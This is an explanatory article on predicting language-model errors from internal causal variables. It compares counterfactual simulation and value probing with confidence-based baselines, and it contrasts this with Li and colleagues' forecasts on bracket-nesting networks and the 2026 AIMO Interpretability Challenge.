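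where $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are the familiar prompts, $v$ is the value that the variable $V$ should have on $x$, and $H(b_i; V = v)$ is the algorithm's answer on $b_i$ with the variable set to $v$. This is simply IIA with $x$ as the only source. Ordinary IIA averages over many sources to judge a hypothesis, while this score judges whether the mechanism still works on one particular input.

Huang and colleagues infer $v$ either from the new prompt or from the model's own answer to it. The second method can give a wrong answer a high score, because the swaps still succeed when the model computes the wrong value but stores and uses it in the normal way.

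Their other method, value probing, takes less computation. They train a small classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the located activations, then apply it to the new prompt. If the classifier is 98% confident that the value is "first", they predict that the model will answer correctly. If it is split 55 to 45 between the two values, the activations lie near the boundary between them, and an error is more likely.

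Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which is useful when errors are rare. But counterfactual simulation takes $k$ times as many runs as producing the answer, plus the search for the variable. The researchers left it out of their experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model because of the compute it requires. Value probing takes about half as many runs as producing the answer.

### Five tasks with altered prompts

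Huang and colleagues compared their methods with two kinds of baseline. One was the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to the words of its answer. The other was a correctness probe, a classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers, regardless of the activations' causal role.

They altered each task's prompts in two ways that shouldn't affect the correct method of solving it, and chose alterations that lowered the model's accuracy. This table shows one alteration per task. Apart from the model's accuracy, the figures are AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones, first on familiar prompts and then on altered ones. Each confidence figure is the best of four variants.

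| Task | Alteration | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at the last position | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the name that isn't repeated | Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Say whether a price is within a range | Another currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
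| Name the country of a city | Template in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.69 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | A misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

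Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten altered versions, and its advantage was clearest where confidence predicted poorly. In the city task, for instance, the researchers began the prompt with two worked examples from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored at most 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

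The results are less impressive on some other tasks. On longer Harry Potter passages, confidence did better than counterfactual simulation, 0.93 to 0.86. The 0.86 on the price task depends on a rule for extracting "yes" or "no" from the model's text, and without that rule the score was 0.62. The near-perfect scores on the name task have little practical value, because a few lines of code could check those answers without looking inside the model. The exam questions are more realistic, but the algorithm for them only tracks the position of the chosen option and contains nothing about law or algebra. It is badly under-specified, which probably explains why it predicts errors only slightly better than confidence.

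Counterfactual simulation differs from the baselines both in which activations it uses and in how it uses them. Training the same correctness probe on different activations is a fairer test of whether causal variables are better predictors. Averaged over the ten altered versions, the probe scored 0.78 on causal variables, 0.71 at the last position and 0.68 on activations outside the causal variables. Causal variables therefore seem to be more robust predictors, but by less than the counterfactual simulation results suggest. Huang and colleagues also chose the locations partly by how well they predicted correctness on familiar prompts, not just by their causal role.

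A strong causal role didn't guarantee good predictions either. Locations with a higher IIA usually predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had a very high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right, so they don't help identify errors.

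### Why the studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues accept Huang's finding that causal features predicted errors better, but argue that in their own networks some causal experiments mislead researchers about what a feature can predict. The findings are compatible, because causal features can be better predictors on average while some non-causal or harmful features also predict well. Li and colleagues didn't test whether causally identified features would have predicted the bracket rule better than attention patterns did.

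The studies also predict different things. Li and colleagues compare many networks, so they can use any trace that learning the nesting rule usually leaves, even one that plays no part in applying the rule. Huang and colleagues compare one network's answers. A feature present in every run can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so they need something that changes when the usual computation fails.

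Li and colleagues can also make their forecast before anyone has written a new input, whereas counterfactual simulation needs the activations from that input. It checks by intervention whether the rest of the model can still use them. It repeats this causal test on each altered prompt, so its success on those prompts is unsurprising in that respect. This matters because, in the bracket results, heads that behaved one way on familiar strings sometimes behaved differently on new ones.

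The tasks probably contribute too. The bracket networks' training did not determine what they should do with the new strings, so their internals could behave erratically on those strings. Huang's alterations left the task the same, and the model still answered most of the altered prompts correctly, so it is more likely that the original mechanism was still in use.

Finally, the two teams mean different things by a causal role. Flattening a head's attention tests whether the network does better or worse without that attention pattern, while an interchange intervention tests for a specific change in the answer. A sign-matching head could fail the ablation test and still carry information about nesting that an interchange intervention would detect, but Li and colleagues didn't run one.

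### Whether prediction can certify a mechanism

Li and colleagues defend their approach with a comparison from genetics. Red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers, so it is a useful predictor, although dyeing someone's hair would not change how the drugs work. They take the instrumentalist view that a scientific model is good if it predicts well, even if the things it describes aren't real parts of the mechanism. On this view, accurate forecasts are enough to justify using the nesting heads.

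That is a reasonable standard for someone who only wants to know which networks to trust. Meeting it isn't enough to establish a mechanistic hypothesis, which claims that the network uses the quantity in question. For example, the hypothesis "this network rejects badly nested strings because its sign-matching heads find the violations" would give mostly correct predictions, even though the ablations are evidence against it.

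Counterfactual simulation provides better evidence because it includes an intervention. If copying a variable's value from a new input reliably changes the answer as the algorithm predicts, the mechanism can still use that value. This helps detect distribution-bound hypotheses, since it can show on which inputs a mechanism stops working. But because the evidence comes from the intervention, it has the same weaknesses as IIA with a learned alignment. A high AUROC also shows that the variable's failures coincide with the model's errors. Huang and colleagues propose using the AUROC to choose between two locations with similar IIA, which seems sensible if the purpose is to predict errors. A low AUROC doesn't refute a causal role, as the variables in early layers show.

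### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

A 2026 competition applies this kind of forecasting to much stronger models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), the proposal for the event, cites both studies. The event is part of the competition programme at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. It uses problems and models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest in which AI systems solve olympiad-level mathematics.

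Entrants to the AIMO Interpretability Challenge receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change. The changes include rewording the problem, renaming its variables, adding irrelevant information and adding typos. The organisers label a case "not robust" if the model fails on most of the altered versions. On one problem, rewording lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%. The organisers planned 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for the final test, with at least eight models, which gives roughly 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website describes the task slightly differently, as distinguishing a model that passes all robustness checks from one that relies on at least one spurious pattern.

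There are no final results yet. The proposal schedules the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026, and the website gives 25 October as the deadline for entries. In preliminary tests on one model with 8 billion parameters, a probe of internal activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainties in these two accuracy figures were about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the probe may be no better than chance.

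Entrants could score well in the competition without understanding a mechanism. Štefánik and colleagues allow them to use weights, activations, token probabilities or any other statistic, including ones that require no access to the model's internals. The types of model in the final test also appear in the public data, so entrants could do fairly well by learning which models are fragile in general, much as the training settings alone predicted the bracket rule. The organisers plan to report accuracy separately for each model, which would help to expose this approach, because a model's identity alone can't distinguish its robust answers from its fragile ones.
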